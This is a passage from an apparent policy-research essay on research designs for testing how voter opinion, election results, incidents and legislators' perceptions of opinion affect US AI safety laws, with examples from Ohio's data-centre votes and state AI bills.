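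Local limits on data centres and frontier laws also impose different costs on companies. A company that loses a vote in one town can often build elsewhere, and many projects already under way have legal protection. National Law Review adds that owners of existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they face less new competition. Developers can't avoid a frontier law on sales by building elsewhere, so they have more reason to fight it.

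The victories also came in places where they were likely. Citizens rather than officials began more than half of the measures. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports an October poll in which 57 per cent of Ohio adults supported legal restrictions on the largest data centres. The side favouring limits won a larger share than that in 16 of the 18 communities. Voters differ from adults in general, but campaigners also had good reason to start where opposition to data centres was strongest.

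Ohio's many measures may reflect organisation that turned ordinary levels of opposition into votes, rather than unusual hostility among its people. In a December 2025 survey, Clark and Halsey (2026) found that over 60 per cent of American registered voters opposed local data centres, with little difference between regions. Ohio had more than 200 projects planned or under construction and a statewide coalition that helped towns draft ballot language.

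Opposition to data centres is a poor proxy for fear of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 54 per cent of non-users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. But 64 per cent of non-users and 60 per cent of heavy users opposed a nearby data centre. Many people who voted for a ban may have no view on how developers should test frontier models.

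Bills before the same legislature would make a cleaner comparison, since voters decide none of them directly. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect households from the costs of supplying data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. If it passes and frontier AI bills stall, direct voting can't explain the difference. The comparison is still imperfect because the bill also changes federal permitting, which may have attracted senators who care little about protecting households.

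### State opinion and state laws

Researchers could estimate support for AI rules in every state and check whether bills are more likely to pass where support is higher, as Lax and Phillips did for other policies. They could use the 50-state survey of nearly 21,000 people described in the Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025) and the outcomes of the 1,134 AI bills introduced that year.

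Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI* reports that opinion in this survey did not follow the usual red-blue divide, which would help researchers separate the effect of public opinion from that of party control. People in Missouri and Washington expressed the strongest views about a lack of oversight, while those in New York and Tennessee worried most about government overreach. But New York passed the RAISE Act, which does not fit a simple theory that demand produces laws, although the survey asked about federal regulation.

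The main threat to this design is that support varies too little. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly all the competitive states and districts surveyed, every AI proposal had two-thirds support in both parties. An average state in the 50-state survey has about 420 respondents and a margin of error of five points. If true support ranges only from 65 to 72 per cent, most of the measured differences between states will be noise. Researchers would also have to measure opinion before a bill passes, because a new law can reduce demand.

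Comparing states over time can also show whether a law changes conduct. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) does this for state laws on AI-generated campaign material. It compares candidates who ran after their state's law took effect with earlier candidates in the same state and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. This controls for lasting differences between states, such as political culture, and for national changes that affect everyone. The results could still be misleading if a state passed its law because AI use was about to surge.

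Frontier laws are much harder to study this way. Every large American developer sells in California, so there is no similar group of companies that SB 53 doesn't cover. Researchers could compare developers just above and below the law's $500 million revenue threshold, but there are too few of them for a reliable estimate.

### Close elections

When a candidate wins by a fraction of a percentage point, the result is nearly random. Districts that narrowly elected a supporter of strict AI rules should therefore resemble districts that narrowly rejected one. If their representatives later vote differently, the election probably caused the difference.

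David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler used this method on the House of Representatives in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (2004). They found that voters mostly choose between candidates' fixed positions and do little to move the winner's positions towards the middle. If that holds for AI, voters will influence safety rules more by replacing members of Congress than by making sitting members fear defeat.

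Close races are difficult to use as evidence because they usually decide between a Democrat and a Republican, who differ on much more than AI. Races between two members of the same party, which California's primary system sometimes produces, would be better evidence, but few of them are close and few are decided by AI. The 2026 results and the networks' spending records are already available, but the new members have yet to vote, so there are no outcomes to study.

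### Laws before and after an incident

Researchers can compare the months just before an unexpected accident with the months just after it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applied this method to 17 events in the history of self-driving cars, including fatal crashes, company decisions and new government policies. It compared a measure of risk based on incident reports in the six months before each event with the same measure in the six months after.

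In March 2018, an Uber test car was involved in a fatal crash and Uber suspended testing. The study gives both events the same estimate, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations, because the same months come before and after each. The fall was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.705). Even a significant result could not have shown whether the crash or the suspension caused the fall, and the events of 2026 pose the same problem.

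Opinion is easier to track because researchers can measure it every day. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a survey that has questioned 11 American adults a day since April 2024 in order to have data from before, during and after an unforeseen event. Comparing the 30 days before the Hugging Face disclosure with the 30 days after it would give 330 people per group. The margin of error on the difference in support would be about eight points, which could reveal a large shift but not a modest one.

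Laws take longer to change, which gives other causes time to interfere. Legislative calendars could help separate these causes, because nobody chose the session dates with AI in mind. California's session ran until the end of August, whereas Illinois legislators had finished their regular session before the July break-ins. If bills became stricter in states that were still in session, while proposals elsewhere did not change until after the election, the break-ins would be a more likely cause than party control. But states with long sessions tend to be large and have more staff, so they might have responded faster to any event.

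### Experiments on rivals and enforcement

The experiment outlined earlier varies what respondents hear about China's safety tests. Researchers could also vary whether respondents hear that the American regulator can fine companies. Comparing responses across the four combinations would show whether people care about Chinese rules, about penalties, or about penalties only when China has rules too.

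With 4,000 respondents and support near 60 per cent, the margin of error would be about three points for the effect of either fact and about six points for how much one fact changes the effect of the other. Detecting a small interaction would therefore require a much larger sample.

The experiment could also measure discernment, the δ in the earlier model, by recording how much less people support a law when it carries no fines. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from an advocacy group that favours regulation, found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one. But that question stated the difference, which a headline about a new law might not. In a harder test, participants would read a realistic news story that mentioned the lack of fines only near the end, and researchers would check who noticed.

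Respondents may also draw conclusions that the researchers didn't intend. Someone told that China has adopted a rule may decide that the rule must be cheap or sensible, and support it for that reason. Follow-up questions about cost and effectiveness would help detect this.

Existing AI experiments have covered only part of this design. Lundgren and Tallberg varied neither penalties nor rivals' conduct. A mid-2024 survey varied the number of countries in an international AI agreement and whether anyone would enforce it, but respondents couldn't tell from the number whether China was a member.

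### What officials believe voters want

Politicians respond to the public opinion they perceive, so surveys of voters can't fully explain what politicians do. Most surveys of officials have asked about their own views. In a March 2026 poll of 40 Ohio legislators, 73 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans wanted federal regulation of AI (Axios, *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, 2026). *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that support for regulation rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in 2023. ChatGPT's release came between the two surveys, but so did a great deal of news coverage and lobbying.

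*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which stories about AI persuaded state legislators as effectively as expert information did. A vivid incident might therefore influence lawmakers directly, without any change in what voters want.

A better survey for this purpose would ask legislators to estimate their district's support for a specific AI law, so that researchers could compare the estimates with local polls. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron did this for other issues in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018). They found that American politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. If legislators similarly underestimate support for AI rules, they will underestimate the reward for passing them.

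Researchers could then give half the legislators the correct figure and compare how the two groups vote. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson did this in New Mexico in 2008 with a spending proposal, and legislators who received their district's results were more likely to vote with their constituents. Corrections can also change the attitudes legislators report. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) found this effect in an experiment with 534 state legislators.

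Low response rates are the main threat to surveys of officials, since the legislators who reply may be the ones most interested in AI. An experiment fails if legislators who receive the figures share them with colleagues who were not meant to see them. If accurate information didn't change how legislators voted, researchers would still have to find out why. Legislators might fear donors more than voters, or correctly believe that few people would choose a candidate based on the issue.

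### How strong the evidence is

Studies of AI itself provide the most evidence about public opinion and the least about enforcement and how rivals behave. For those last two, the best evidence comes from laboratory games and environmental policy.

| Condition | Experimental, on AI | Observational, on AI | By analogy | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk awareness | moderate: a safety purpose attracts support, and arguments about cost reduce it | moderate: people who expect harm want more regulation | moderate: players contribute more when a loss is likelier | proof that greater fear led to a law |
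| Salience | none | weak: attention rose in 2026 along with several other possible causes | moderate: state laws follow opinion more closely on salient issues | a comparison that separates salience from party control |
| Responsive institutions | weak: stories about AI persuade legislators, but their votes are untested | moderate: voters overturned officials' decisions on data centres | moderate: legislators told of local opinion voted closer to it | surveys of what officials think voters want on AI |
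| Enforcement | none on companies | weak: few laws and hardly any cases | moderate: groups preserve a resource when a vote binds everyone | similar companies with and without a binding rule |
| Rivals' matching | none that varied China's rules | weak: the EU's delay fits several explanations | mixed: small effects on climate opinion, larger ones from trade penalties | a test of how American voters or lawmakers react to Chinese rules |
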